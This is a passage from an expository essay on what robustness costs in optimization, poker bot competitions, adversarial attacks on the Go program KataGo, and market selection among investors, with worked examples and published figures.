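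The result depends on a smooth reward and on being able to make small changes. In the truck example, the only options were the mountain road and the valley road, so no small change was possible and the price jumped from zero to 20%. In a linear program, the optimum usually sits at a corner of the permitted region, where the slope is not zero, so even a small move away can worsen the objective in proportion to the size of the move.

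### Waiting

The problems so far ask for the whole plan in advance, but many real plans leave some decisions for later. Ben-Tal, Goryashko and colleagues (2004), in *Adjustable Robust Solutions of Uncertain Linear Programs*, divided the variables into non-adjustable ones, which the planner must fix before seeing the data, and adjustable ones, which can wait. With x for the early decisions and y for the late ones, the problem becomes

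max over x of [ min over u in U of ( max over y of f(x, y, u) ) ].

The planner picks y after seeing u, so y only has to suit the conditions that actually occur.

*Pareto Adaptive Robust Optimality via a Fourier-Motzkin Elimination Lens* (Bertsimas, ten Eikelder and colleagues, 2020) gives a simplified example from radiation therapy. A tumour has two parts that each need a dose between 50 and 60 units, and measurements halfway through the treatment show how much each part needs. Both parts receive the same dose, in two stages of 20 to 40 units each. The doctor wants the lowest possible total because healthy tissue absorbs a share of it.

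A doctor who fixes both doses in advance must give 60 units in total. One who gives 25 units and then waits for the measurements can stop at 50 if neither part needs more. The worst case is 60 either way, so comparing worst cases would show no benefit from waiting.

Schwientek and colleagues also calculated what their distillation column would cost if its operators could not adjust the controls. The table gives normalized costs, and each robust design's operating cost is for its worst scenario.

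| | Nominal design | Robust, adjustable controls | Robust, fixed controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible capital cost | 0.339 | 0.387 | 0.504 |
| Lowest possible operating cost | 0.902 | 0.945 | 1.253 |

The cheapest robust column costs 49% more to build than the cheapest nominal one if its controls are fixed, and 14% more if they are adjustable. The lowest operating cost is 39% above the nominal figure with fixed controls and 5% above it with adjustable ones. Much of the difference comes from the reflux ratio, which sets how much condensed vapour flows back into the column. A higher ratio gives purer products but uses more heat. Operators who can't change the ratio must always keep it high enough for the most difficult feed, which means at least 1.27. With adjustable controls, it never has to exceed 0.83.

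Waiting makes the problem harder to compute, because the planner now needs a rule that gives y for every possible u, and there are infinitely many such rules. A common shortcut is to allow only linear decision rules, such as "next month's production equals a constant plus a fixed fraction of this month's demand". The planner then only has to find the constants and fractions.

de Ruiter, Brekelmans and den Hertog (2015), in *The impact of the existence of multiple adjustable robust solutions*, reran the production problem that Ben-Tal and colleagues had used to introduce the method. It has three factories and uncertain demand. When demand could differ from the forecast by up to 2.5%, a plan that fixed all production in advance cost 35,279, and the best plan with linear rules cost 33,932 on average, or 3.8% less. At the other levels tested, from 5% to 20%, no fixed plan could satisfy the constraints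 at all.

Waiting helps only if the information arrives while the planner can still act on it. For example, the relief agency can't adjust its route after a landslide has destroyed the truck.

### Choosing among ties

Many plans can share the same worst case, as the relief agency's did when both roads washed out. Iancu and Trichakis, in *Pareto Efficiency in Robust Optimization* (2014), call a robust plan Pareto robustly optimal if no other robust plan does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. A planner who chooses a plan without this property gives up performance in at least one scenario without gaining any protection.

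The usual remedy is to solve the robust problem to find the best worst-case value, then choose the plan with the best nominal result among those that achieve this value. The second problem is about as easy to solve as the first. Iancu and Trichakis found significant potential gains in portfolio selection, inventory management and project planning.

de Ruiter and colleagues measured how much the choice can matter. The table shows three robust plans for the three factories when demand can be up to 20% above or below the forecast.

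| Robust plan | Worst-case cost | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average cost | 44,273 | 35,077 |
| First one the software returned | 44,273 | 40,174 |
| Highest average cost | 44,273 | 42,766 |

For one possible course of demand, the last plan costs 59.4% more than the first. de Ruiter and colleagues also minimized the average cost directly, while still requiring the plan to satisfy its constraints for every permitted demand, and got an average of 35,066. Compared with that, planning for the worst-case cost appears to raise the average by 14.6% if the planner accepts the software's first answer, but by only 0.03% if the planner chooses well among the tied plans. Satisfying the constraints for every demand also adds to the cost, but this comparison does not measure that increase.

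Careless tie-breaking can also hide the value of waiting. At the 2.5% level, the worst of the adjustable robust plans costs 35,105 on average, only 0.5% less than the fixed plan. A researcher whose software returned that plan might conclude that adjustable production has little benefit.

In practice, managers often recalculate the plan every period and carry out only the current step. When de Ruiter and colleagues simulated this, the gap in average cost between the best and worst plans fell from 21.9% to 0.1%. Almost all the ties concerned later decisions, which the managers would replace anyway.

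Ties matter more for decisions that can't be changed later, such as where to build. Bertsimas and colleagues generated 250 problems in which a company chooses which of 40 sites to open, then ships goods to 20 customers once it knows their demand. In 31% of the problems, their tie-breaking method opened different sites from the ordinary adjustable method. In those cases, the median saving in nominal cost was 0.54% and the largest was 2.15%. In the scenario where the two plans differed most, the median saving was 1.5% and the largest 4.5%. A few of the new plans had higher nominal costs, since the method doesn't guarantee an improvement in every scenario.

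Tie-breaking removes waste, but it can't choose between plans that are good in different scenarios. If the relief agency's set includes the loss of both roads, the two-step method rules out leaving the trucks in the depot, then picks the plan with the best nominal result, which sends every truck down the highway. The agency then has no protection against an ordinary flood, because it added a scenario in which no plan could help.

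### Starting from a target

All these methods still require someone to decide how much error to guard against. Managers may find it easier to name the result they need. Robust satisficing, which Daniel Long, Melvyn Sim and Minglong Zhou developed, starts from such a target, τ, and looks for the plan that falls short of it most slowly as the model gets worse:

minimize k, subject to τ − E_P[f(x, u)] ≤ k × d(P, P_nom) for every distribution P.

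Here d is the distance between a distribution P and the nominal one. The fragility k is the largest shortfall per unit of model error. Every permitted plan reaches the target under the nominal model, so the planner knows the maximum price of robustness in advance. If the best nominal result is 100 loads and the target is 90, the price can't exceed 10%.

A simpler version of the idea is to choose the plan that can withstand the largest model error before it misses the target. The two versions can lead to different choices. In the relief agency's original choice, for example, model error can be measured by the probability p that the highway floods, which is forecast to be 0. The highway plan averages 100 − 60p loads and the split plan 94 − 14p.

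| | Highway plan | Split plan |
|---|---|---|
| **Target of 90 loads** | | |
| Meets the target up to p = | 16.7% | 28.6% |
| Fragility k | 50 | 10 |
| **Target of 93 loads** | | |
| Meets the target up to p = | 11.7% | 7.1% |
| Fragility k | 53 | 13 |

With a target of 90, the split plan is better on both measures. With a target of 93, the highway plan can withstand a higher flood probability before it misses the target, but then it misses by much more. An agency that loses its contract at the first missed target should prefer the highway plan, while one that pays a fine for every missing load has more reason to split its trucks.

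The dispatcher who stopped at the first plan delivering 90 loads also worked to a target, but got no guaranteed protection in return for the lost deliveries. Robust satisficing uses the gap between the target and the best possible result to gain protection.

*Robust Conic Satisficing* (2021) summarizes the evidence for robust satisficing. In numerical tests by Long, Sim and Zhou, the method's solutions dominated those of data-driven robust optimization. In separate machine-learning tests, it also generally did better when the researchers tuned both methods on held-out data. These results come from researchers who helped develop the method.

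Later versions change what counts as model error. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) limits how far each individual result can miss the target, in proportion to its prediction error, rather than limiting an average over a distribution. *Robust Bayesian Satisficing* (2023) applies the idea to an agent that is still learning what its actions do. Each round, the agent picks the action with the lowest estimated fragility. An action that can't reach the target even under the nominal distribution counts as infinitely fragile.

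An engineer can also cap the price of robustness and look for the largest uncertainty set that a design can cover within that limit. Schwientek and colleagues propose this approach, known as inverse robustness, as a next step for chemical plants.

The usefulness of a target depends on the reason for choosing it. In the truck example, any target above 94 rules out the split plan, however likely a flood is.

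### When the price turns out negative

The price of robustness compares two plans under the nominal model, so it can't be negative. But the nominal model is an estimate, and an optimizer tends to pick the plan whose value the estimate overstates most.

Suppose the agency has ten possible routes, each of which would deliver 90 loads. Its forecasts are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 loads. The highest of the ten forecasts will average 97.7 loads, so if the agency takes that route, it should expect to deliver nearly 8 loads fewer than forecast. With a hundred routes, the expected shortfall rises to 12.5 loads. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimizer's curse in 2006. Choosing the highest forecast produces it even when no single forecast is biased.

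When every forecast is equally unreliable, the curse leads to disappointment but not to a worse choice. It changes the choice when some forecasts are less reliable than others. Suppose routes in the region deliver 90 loads on average, with a standard deviation of 5. A familiar route has a forecast of 94 with a standard error of 1, and an unfamiliar one has a forecast of 97 with a standard error of 10. Bayes' rule pulls both forecasts towards 90, and it pulls the less reliable one further. The familiar route should then deliver 93.8 loads and the unfamiliar one 91.4.

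An aggressive optimizer takes the unfamiliar route. A robust planner who allows for an error of one standard deviation compares 93 loads on the familiar route with 87 on the unfamiliar one, and takes the familiar route. By the usual formula, the price of robustness is 3%, but the robust planner delivers 2.4 more loads on average than the aggressive optimizer.

The planner could get the same gain by correcting the forecasts before optimizing. The familiar route would then also be the nominal optimum, so the price of robustness would be zero. Part of the benefit of a robust objective can therefore come from compensating for a nominal model that doesn't account for how unreliable its forecasts are.

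A well-known example of this problem comes from investing. In 2009 Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal tested 14 portfolio models on seven data sets. None consistently beat splitting the money equally among all the assets, whether measured by return per unit of risk, return adjusted for the investor's risk aversion, or the amount of trading required. They estimated that an optimizer would need about 3,000 months (250 years) of data to beat equal weighting with 25 assets, and about 6,000 months (500 years) with 50.

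Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington replied in 2010 that the problem was the inputs, because the earlier tests had estimated expected returns from short, recent samples. When they used longer samples, or even simple but plausible assumptions, their optimized portfolios usually beat equal weighting. Both findings can be true, since the optimizer's curse gets worse as the errors grow relative to the real differences between assets.

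Equal weighting resembles an extremely cautious portfolio. If the errors in the expected returns are independent and equally large, the ellipsoidal reserve described earlier is smallest when the investor spreads the money evenly, so a robust portfolio moves towards equal weights as the investor asks for more protection. But the 2009 results are weak evidence for robust objectives in general, because many of the 14 models included some correction for estimation error and those did not consistently beat equal weighting either.

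Direct tests show at best small gains in expected performance. Gotoh and colleagues fitted a model for diagnosing breast cancer to 569 cases. Setting δ = 0.2 improved its expected score on new data by 1.1% and lowered the variance by 33%, so the price of robustness was slightly negative. At δ = 0.4, the score was about the same as without robustness and the variance was almost 40% lower. In the portfolio example, however, every level of robustness lowered expected utility, even though estimates from 50 months of data can be quite inaccurate.

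Their theory explains why such gains are small. Decisions fitted to limited data scatter around the best decision, and any deviation from it lowers the average reward. A little robustness can reduce this scatter in some problems but increase it in others. The effect on the average reward is proportional to δ/n, so it shrinks toward zero as the data accumulate.

*Robust decision-making under risk and ambiguity* (2021) measures how wrong a model has to be before a robust decision rule outperforms an ordinary one. It tests two robust rules, built for uncertainty sets with confidence levels of 50% and 95%. The simulations follow the worst case of a set whose size varies. The 50% rule outperformed the ordinary one only when that set's confidence level exceeded about 20%, and the 95% rule only at about 50%. This test favoured the robust rules because the model's errors were always the most harmful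 ones the set allowed.

### Failures outside the set

None of these methods protects against a failure that the planner left out of the model. In Gotoh and colleagues' approach, the adversary can only reweight past observations. If the 50 months of returns include no crash, every reweighting gives a crash a probability of zero, even at δ = 63. Robust satisficing limits the relief agency's shortfall for every possible flood probability, but it sets no limit for a landslide on the hill road, which isn't in the model.

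Removing waste can make such failures worse. In the radiation example, any first dose between 20 and 30 units is equally good as long as the tumour needs no more than 60. A first dose of 35 looks wasteful, because the second stage adds at least 20 units and the total can't be less than 55. But the second stage can add at most 40 units, so if the tumour turns out to need 68, a doctor who started with 20 can reach only 60, while one who started with 30 can reach 70. The first dose of 35 that looked wasteful would have covered any need up to 75.

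## Opponents who search for weaknesses

When an opponent can study a plan and choose the reply that hurts it most, the worst case is no longer an unlikely accident. If a relief agency sends every truck down the highway, that choice doesn't make a flood more likely, but raiders would watch the trucks and wait on whichever road they used.

The simplest setting for this problem is a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Here the nominal model is a guess about how the opponent plays, and the uncertainty set contains every strategy the opponent could use.

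### Exploitability

Write u(σ, τ) for a player's expected winnings with strategy σ against an opponent who uses τ. The most that any strategy can guarantee is the value of the game,

v = max over σ of [ min over τ of u(σ, τ) ],

which is the robust objective from the first section. The exploitability of a strategy is how far below v the best possible reply can push it:

ex(σ) = v − min over τ of u(σ, τ).

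An equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability. A player who uses one can expect at least v against any opponent, even one who knows the full strategy.

Suppose two people play rock-paper-scissors for $1 a round, and one plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each. The table gives the other player's expected result over 100 rounds.

| Strategy | Against the biased opponent | Against the best reply |
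|---|---|---|
| Each move a third of the time | $0 | $0 |
| Paper two-thirds, rock one-third | +$17 | −$33 |
| Always paper | +$25 | −$100 |

The equilibrium strategy, in the first row, can't lose on average but earns nothing from the opponent's bias, so the price of robustness is all $25. The middle strategy earns two-thirds of the $25 at a third of the risk.

The best choice depends on how much the player trusts the model. Suppose the opponent is biased with probability p, and otherwise knows the player's strategy and replies perfectly. Equilibrium play is best when p is below 2/3, the middle strategy is best when p is between 2/3 and 8/9, and always playing paper is best when p is above 8/9.

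### What it costs to exploit a poker player

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, applied this reasoning to poker. Their restricted Nash response maximizes

p × (winnings against the model) + (1 − p) × (winnings against the best reply),

the same kind of weighted sum that Xu and Mannor proposed for Markov decision processes. To compute it, they add a hidden coin toss at the start of each hand. With probability p the opponent has to follow the model, and otherwise the opponent plays freely. An equilibrium of this altered game gives the response. They prove that no strategy with the same exploitability or less can win more against the model.

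They tested the method on two-player limit Texas hold'em, in which bet sizes are fixed. The game has about 10^18 states, so they computed strategies for a smaller version that treats similar hands as identical. They built a best response and a restricted Nash response to each of seven poker programs, choosing p to keep each restricted response's exploitability near 100 thousandths of a bet per hand. For scale, a player who folds every hand loses 750. Each response then played all seven programs and a near-equilibrium program. The table shows their average results, in thousandths of a bet per hand.

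| Strategy | Against the program it was built for | Against the others |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 563 | −152 |
| Restricted Nash response | 207 | 35 |
| Near-equilibrium program, same opponents | 64 | 55 |

The best response to a weak program called A60 won 2,170 from A60 and lost between 305 and 701 to every other opponent. Two very weak programs account for most of the first row's 563. Without them, the three figures in the middle column are 145, 115 and 63, so the restricted response keeps about four-fifths of the possible winnings against competent opponents.

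The restricted responses also worked better for a player that adapts. Johanson and colleagues gave a learning algorithm four counter-strategies to choose from during a match, then tested it against two programs that none of the four had been built to beat. The algorithm won more than the near-equilibrium program did when it chose among restricted responses, but did poorly when it chose among best responses.

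### Two ways to score a tournament

The Annual Computer Poker Competition, which began in 2006, has used two main scoring rules. Total bankroll adds up each program's winnings against all the others. Instant runoff removes the program with the worst result, recalculates the scores without it, and repeats until one program is left.

In theory, the runoff ensures that an equilibrium player reaches the final, apart from luck and ties. If the players take turns in each seat, the value of the game is zero, so an equilibrium player's expected total is never negative. All the totals in a round add up to zero, so the equilibrium player can come last only if everyone is tied. Ranking by total bankroll gives no such protection, because a rival may win far more from the weak players.

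Both effects appear in the 2008 no-limit event, where players can bet any amount. The *2008 Poker Bot Competition Summary* (2008) lists these results, in small bets per hand.

| Program | Against Ballarat, the weakest entrant | Average against the other two | Average overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tartanian2 | 5.37 | −0.62 | 1.38 |
| BluffBot 3.0 | 2.57 | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| Hyperborean08 | 2.13 | 0.37 | 0.95 |

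Tartanian2 won the most chips by taking more than twice as much from Ballarat as anyone else did. Once the runoff had removed Ballarat, Tartanian2 was last of the three remaining entrants, and Hyperborean08 won the event even though its overall average was the lowest of the three. In the limit event, GS4-Beta came first on chips but beat only four of its eight opponents, while Hyperborean08-Equilibrium came third on chips and beat all eight. Without the two weakest entrants, GS4-Beta would have dropped to fifth on chips.

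The next table compares winners under the two kinds of rule. In its early years, the competition used related events instead of the runoff: in 2006 a count of opponents beaten, and in 2007 an "equilibrium" event.

| Contest | Most chips | Runoff or related event |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 limit | Hyperborean | Hyperborean |
| 2007 limit | Qeqbot | Hyperborean07 |
| 2008 limit | GS4-Beta | Hyperborean08-Equilibrium |
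| 2008 no-limit | Tartanian2 | Hyperborean08 |
| 2010 limit | PULPO | Rockhopper |
| 2010 no-limit | Tartanian4 | HyperboreanNL |
| 2014 no-limit | Tartanian7 | Tartanian7 |
| 2016 no-limit | Baby Tartanian8 | Baby Tartanian8 |
| 2017 no-limit | Intermission | Intermission |

*The 2006 AAAI Computer Poker Competition* (Littman and Zinkevich) gives the 2006 results. Those for 2007 and 2010 come from the University of Alberta's Computer Poker Research Group (2010), which entered the Hyperborean programs. The two rules produced different winners in all five listed contests from 2007 to 2010, and the same winner in the three later ones. A program that is far enough ahead can win under either rule. The choice of rule still affected lower places in 2017. PokerBot5 finished within 1% of the winner on total chips but only fifth in the runoff, according to *2017 No-limit Hold'em results available*.

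The 2016 contest also seemed at first to have different winners by total chips and in the runoff. Spice (2016), in *CMU Pokerbot Extends Hot Streak at Computer Poker Contest*, reported that Baby Tartanian8 had won on total chips and come third in the runoff. The organizer then discovered that faulty random seeds had reduced the effective sample size of the matches between the top programs to about two. The Annual Computer Poker Competition's *ACPC 2016* correction, issued after extra matches, put Baby Tartanian8 first.

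### Low exploitability did not win by itself

These results don't show that the runoff winners were the hardest to exploit. We can check this for 2010 because *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) showed how to compute exact exploitability in the full limit game. Exploitability is again measured in thousandths of a bet per hand.

| Program | Exploitability | Result in 2010 |
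|---|---|---|
| PULPO | 399 | 1st on total bankroll |
| Hyperborean (bankroll entry) | 141 | 2nd on total bankroll |
| Rockhopper | 300 | 1st in the runoff |
| GGValuta | 237 | 2nd in the runoff |
| Hyperborean (runoff entry) | 135 | 3rd in the runoff |

PULPO's designer accepted higher exploitability to win more from weak opponents, and this worked under total bankroll scoring. In the runoff, the most exploitable of the top three agents finished first and the least exploitable finished third.

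The theoretical guarantee is for an exact equilibrium player, and even the best of these programs had an exploitability of 135. The margins between them were much smaller, with Hyperborean losing to Rockhopper by about 3. Exploitability measures how much a program would lose to the best possible reply to its strategy. Finding that reply took a complete copy of the strategy and about 76 days of processor time. The entrants had neither, so none of them could win close to the full 300 from Rockhopper.

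Part of the remaining exploitability came from solving a simplified version of poker, because a program that approximates an equilibrium of the simplified game is safe only against opponents who also play that game. When Johanson, Waugh and colleagues kept improving a strategy within the simplified game, its exploitability in real poker fell quickly at first and then slowly rose. A strategy they computed as if winning paid 7% extra was slightly less exploitable than the ordinary one (227 versus 235).

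### Beating a superhuman Go program

Researchers built an opponent to search for weaknesses in KataGo, an open-source Go program that learns by playing against itself and is far stronger than any human. KataGo in effect models its opponent as another copy of itself.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program only to beat a frozen copy of the Go program KataGo. The attacker could query the copy's move in any position but could not see its network's weights. Trained with 14% of the compute used to train KataGo, it won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 "visits", a measure of how much KataGo searches before each move. That much search is already enough to make KataGo superhuman. At 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, the attacker still won 72% of games.

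The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo by luring it into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it unaided to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games.

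In an ordinary league, the attacker would finish near the bottom and KataGo near the top. Wang and colleagues know of no one who had exploited the weakness since KataGo's release in 2019, although many professionals and enthusiasts used the program. Competition did not remove the flaw, because none of KataGo's opponents was looking for it.

### What the defences achieved and cost

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against this defence and two others (*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, 2024). One alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from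 the network design.

| Defended program | Visits per move | New attacker's win rate | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The last share is large mainly because the transformer had little training. All four attackers used variations on the ring. The variations look alike to a human, and a beginner who can defend against one can defend against the rest, but the programs had to learn each one separately. Tseng and colleagues also mention concurrent work on a hybrid network that was stronger than a conventional one of similar size and more robust to these positions, though still vulnerable.

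Defending against any one known attack took little compute. Over the nine rounds, training the defender took 282 GPU-days, while training the attackers to find its weaknesses took 5,114.

The nine-round defence also made the program weaker in ordinary play. It dropped 107 points on the Elo scale, a standard rating of playing strength, and lost 66% of its games to the undefended version it started from. In principle, a Go program could be robust without losing any strength. A rock-paper-scissors player has to leave the equilibrium strategy to exploit a biased opponent, but a perfect Go player would win every winnable game against both ordinary opponents and those that search for weaknesses. The defended program lost strength because its training and network were limited.

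KataGo's official defence used a much smaller share of attack positions, and the program kept getting stronger. But it also got more training and a better network over the same period, so we can't tell from its progress how much the defence held it back, if at all.

### Which opponents make robustness pay

The Go results allow a rough estimate of how common attackers must be before the nine-round defence is worthwhile. Against an undefended KataGo of equal strength, the undefended program wins half its games and the defended program wins 34%. Against attackers trained to beat them, the undefended program wins about 3% and the defended program about 41%. The defended program wins more games overall if at least 30% of its opponents are attackers. If the attackers only reuse the original trick, which the defended program almost always beats, the threshold drops to about 15%. The 30% figure is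 probably too high, because the attacker used against the defended program was trained more than three times as much as the one that beat the undefended program.

The threshold is close to zero when the ordinary opponents are human. The defended program's estimated rating is 5,017, and the highest rating any human had reached was 3,877. Against a human at that level, a rating drop of 107 points means about one extra loss in 1,500 games. The defence is therefore worthwhile for a program that mostly plays people, even if very few of them know the trick.

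In poker, weak opponents have the opposite effect under total bankroll scoring, which counts the size of each win. They help the program that wins the most from them, as Ballarat helped Tartanian2. Robust players do better when the scoring rule counts only the number of wins or removes weak players early, and when rivals can practise against an exact copy of them. Anyone who can download a program or query it without limit can do this, and the program stays exposed until it changes.

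Poker tournaments and Go leagues also reset the stakes for every match, so a player who lost badly yesterday can do just as much damage today. In a market, traders who lose money have less to bet with the next day, so the mix of opponents gradually changes.

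## Whether markets eliminate investors who plan for the worst

Investors make each bet with the money left from the last one, so their gains and losses multiply from one round to the next. A strategy with a high average result can therefore ruin almost everyone who uses it.

### The growth rate of a fortune

Suppose a gambler can bet any fraction f of her money on a coin at even odds, as often as she likes, and the coin lands heads 60% of the time. Betting on heads multiplies her money by 1 + f when she wins and by 1 − f when she loses. Over many rounds she wins about 60% of the time, so the logarithm of her wealth grows per round by about

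0.6 log(1 + f) + 0.4 log(1 − f).

The table compares three gamblers who each start with $100.

| Stake per round | Average wealth after 100 rounds | Median wealth after 100 rounds | Log growth per round | Log growth if heads is only 55% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $724 | $450 | 0.0150 | 0.0050 |
| 20% | $5,050 | $749 | 0.0201 | −0.0001 |
| 50% | $1.38 million | $3 | −0.0340 | −0.0889 |

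The gambler who stakes 50% has by far the highest expected wealth because of a few extremely lucky runs, but she almost surely goes broke if she keeps playing. Fewer than one such gambler in a hundred reaches $1.38 million by round 100.

A 20% stake gives the fastest growth when heads is 60% likely. *Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008), a survey of the field, calls this growth-maximizing strategy the Kelly rule, after a 1956 paper by John Kelly. For an even-money bet with a chance p of winning, the rule is to stake 2p − 1. When p is 55%, the stake is 10%, so a gambler who stakes 10% behaves exactly like one with a robust objective who believes that the chance of heads lies between 55% and 65%.

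If the 60% estimate is right, the cautious gambler gives up a quarter of the growth rate, and her wealth relative to that of the gambler who bets 20% halves about every 136 rounds. If the true chance of winning is 55%, her wealth grows slowly while the other gambler's does not grow. The two strategies produce equal growth when the true chance is about 57.5%.

The cautious gambler's fortune typically grows almost eightfold in those 136 rounds, even as she falls behind. Falling behind is a problem for her only if something she needs, such as influence over prices, depends on her share of total wealth.

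Biologists call the same principle bet-hedging. Some desert plants leave part of their seed dormant even in a wet year. In a simple example, wet and dry years are equally common, a sprouted seed leaves five seeds in a wet year and none in a dry one, and 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. A line that sprouts all its seeds multiplies by an average of 2.5 a year but dies out in the first dry one. A line that sprouts half of them multiplies by 2.95 in wet years and 0.45 in dry ones. Its average is only 1.7, but it grows by about 15% a year in the long run.

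### Selection when prices move

Unlike the gambler's fixed odds, market prices depend on who has money to spend. In the 1950s the economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued that firms that happened to act like profit maximizers would prosper and expand, even if their managers could not calculate the best policy, while other firms would lose resources. In the 1960s Eugene Fama and Paul Cootner argued similarly that traders who forecast well accumulate wealth, so their forecasts gradually come to determine prices. Blume and Easley named this idea the market selection hypothesis.

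Their main example can be restated as a market in tickets on tomorrow's weather. One ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the other pays $1 if it doesn't. A trader who wants the fastest growth splits her investment between the tickets in proportion to her own estimate of each outcome's probability, whatever the prices are. If every trader does this, the price of the rain ticket is the average of their estimates of the probability of rain, weighted by wealth.

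If trader i thinks the chance of rain is ρ_i, a rainy day multiplies her investment by ρ_i divided by the price. The price is the same for everyone, so it cancels when we compare two traders who save equally. The ratio of i's wealth to j's changes by a factor of

ρ_i / ρ_j on a rainy day, and (1 − ρ_i) / (1 − ρ_j) on a dry one.

If it rains on 60% of days, a trader who believes the chance of rain is 55% loses wealth relative to one who believes it is 60%. Her relative wealth falls at a rate of 0.0051 a day, so it halves every 136 days. The rate is the same as in the gamblers' example because staking 10% of one's money on heads at even odds has the same payoffs as putting 55% on heads and 45% on tails.

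The trader can no longer take comfort in growing wealth, because the tickets only move money between traders. Her wealth shrinks along with her share of the market.

The rate of loss has a general formula, the relative entropy of the true probabilities q with respect to the trader's beliefs:

I(ρ_i) = Σ q_s log(q_s / ρ_is),

where s runs over the possible outcomes. It is zero for a trader with correct beliefs and positive for everyone else. Among equally patient traders, the one with the lowest relative entropy ends up with all the wealth, and prices settle at that trader's beliefs. If nobody is right, the closest wins and prices stay wrong.

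Traders therefore lose whether their estimates are too high or too low. When the true chance is 60%, a trader who believes it is 70% loses 0.0226 a day, more than four times as much as the cautious trader, who believes it is 55%. If these two were alone in the market, the cautious trader would drive out the overconfident one.

Alvaro Sandroni in 2000, and Blume and Easley in 2006, proved much more general versions of this result. They assume that traders can bet on every outcome, which economists call complete markets, and that the economy's total resources stay within fixed limits. A trader vanishes if anyone else has a higher survival index,

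log β_i − I(ρ_i),

where β_i is trader i's discount factor, which is higher for more patient traders. Attitudes to risk don't appear in the index at all.

A small difference in patience can outweigh a mistaken belief. In the ticket example, a trader saves the fraction β_i of her wealth each day and spends the rest. Suppose the trader who believes 55% saves 95.5% of her wealth, while the one with the correct belief saves 95%. The first trader's higher saving rate adds 0.0052 to her index and her error subtracts 0.0051, so she survives and the trader with the correct belief is eliminated.

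### When the less accurate trader wins

Thrift can also reverse the result when markets are incomplete. In another of Blume and Easley's examples, two traders can buy only one asset. One knows that the asset doubles her money each period. The other wrongly believes that it triples his, so he saves more. Her share of their combined wealth falls from half to 1.7% in ten periods. If the two could bet directly on the asset's return, she would take his money instead.

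Economic growth causes other exceptions. Kogan, Ross and colleagues (2009), in *Market Selection*, studied complete markets in which traders differ only in their beliefs. They proved that selection works if either total resources or relative risk aversion is bounded. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly an extra dollar loses its value to a trader as her consumption rises. If it increases without limit, two traders can disagree more and more and still consume nearly equal amounts. Kogan and colleagues also found that a trader whose share of consumption shrinks to nothing may still affect prices, because the effect depends on how much the share fluctuates rather than on how large it is.

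When traders in a growing economy differ in risk aversion, the less risk-averse one tends to survive. Muraviev (2012), in *Market Selection with Learning and Catching Up with the Joneses*, confirmed this in a model where traders also care about the general standard of living. But Blume and Easley point out that the same thing would happen in an economy with no risk. In these models, one number represents both a trader's dislike of risk and their reluctance to postpone consumption, and the more risk-averse trader loses out because of the reluctance to postpone.

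Another argument for the survival of reckless traders rests on a mistake about averages. In 1991 Bradford De Long and colleagues argued that traders who take on too much risk could thrive as a group, because a lucky few would earn enough to make up for the rest. The average wealth of the gamblers who stake 50%, for example, grows by 10% a round in theory, but only an infinite group would always include someone lucky enough to keep the average up. Blume and Easley show that in any finite group, each trader's share of wealth eventually falls to nearly zero, and so does the group's.

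### Investors who dislike ambiguity

Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of not knowing the probabilities. In its most extreme form, it amounts to a robust objective that protects expected utility.

In the weather-ticket example, this investor has an uncertainty set of 50% to 70% for the chance of rain. Traders who know that the true chance is 60% have set the price of a rain ticket at 60 cents. If the worst-case investor bought more rain tickets than dry ones, he would fear that the chance of rain was only 50%, which would make 60 cents too much for a rain ticket. If he bought more dry tickets, he would fear that it was 70%, which would make 40 cents too much for a dry ticket. So he buys equal numbers of both and gets his money back whatever the weather. He survives because the bets he declines are already fairly priced.

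This stops working when the economy as a whole is risky, because somebody has to bear that risk. Suppose good and bad years are equally likely, and the stock market gains 12.5% in a good year and loses 10% in a bad one. Suppose also that growth-maximizing investors who know this own almost everything. At the prices they set, a safe asset returns zero. An investor who fears that bad years may be as much as 60% likely expects stocks to lose 1% a year in the worst case, so he keeps all his money in the safe asset. The others' wealth grows by about 0.6% a year while his stays the same, so his share of the total halves about every 112 years.

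Scott Condie proved the general result in *Living with ambiguity* (2008) for investors who plan for the worst case over a set of probability distributions, with the true distribution strictly inside the set. If the economy has aggregate risk and some expected-utility investor has correct beliefs, a worst-case investor is almost surely eliminated in the long run. The worst-case investor either avoids the risk and misses the reward for bearing it, or holds some of it and acts like a pessimist with wrong beliefs. Without aggregate risk, worst-case investors can insure themselves fully and survive, but then they have no effect on prices.

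Condie's theorem assumes a rival with correct beliefs. If bad years in the example are actually 60% likely and the other investors still believe 50%, their wealth initially shrinks by 1.6% a year while the worst-case investor's wealth holds steady. His wealth relative to theirs doubles in about 43 years.

Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, objected that the worst-case investor in Condie's comparison might lose because of worse information rather than caution, since the rival knows the true distribution and the worst-case investor does not. They therefore gave both types of investor the same correct information and varied only the dislike of ambiguity.

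In their model, nature can use a different probability distribution each period, and investors cannot bet on which one it will use. An investor who assigns probability μ_n to distribution n, and would get expected utility y_n under it, values her prospects at

φ⁻¹( Σ μ_n φ(y_n) ).

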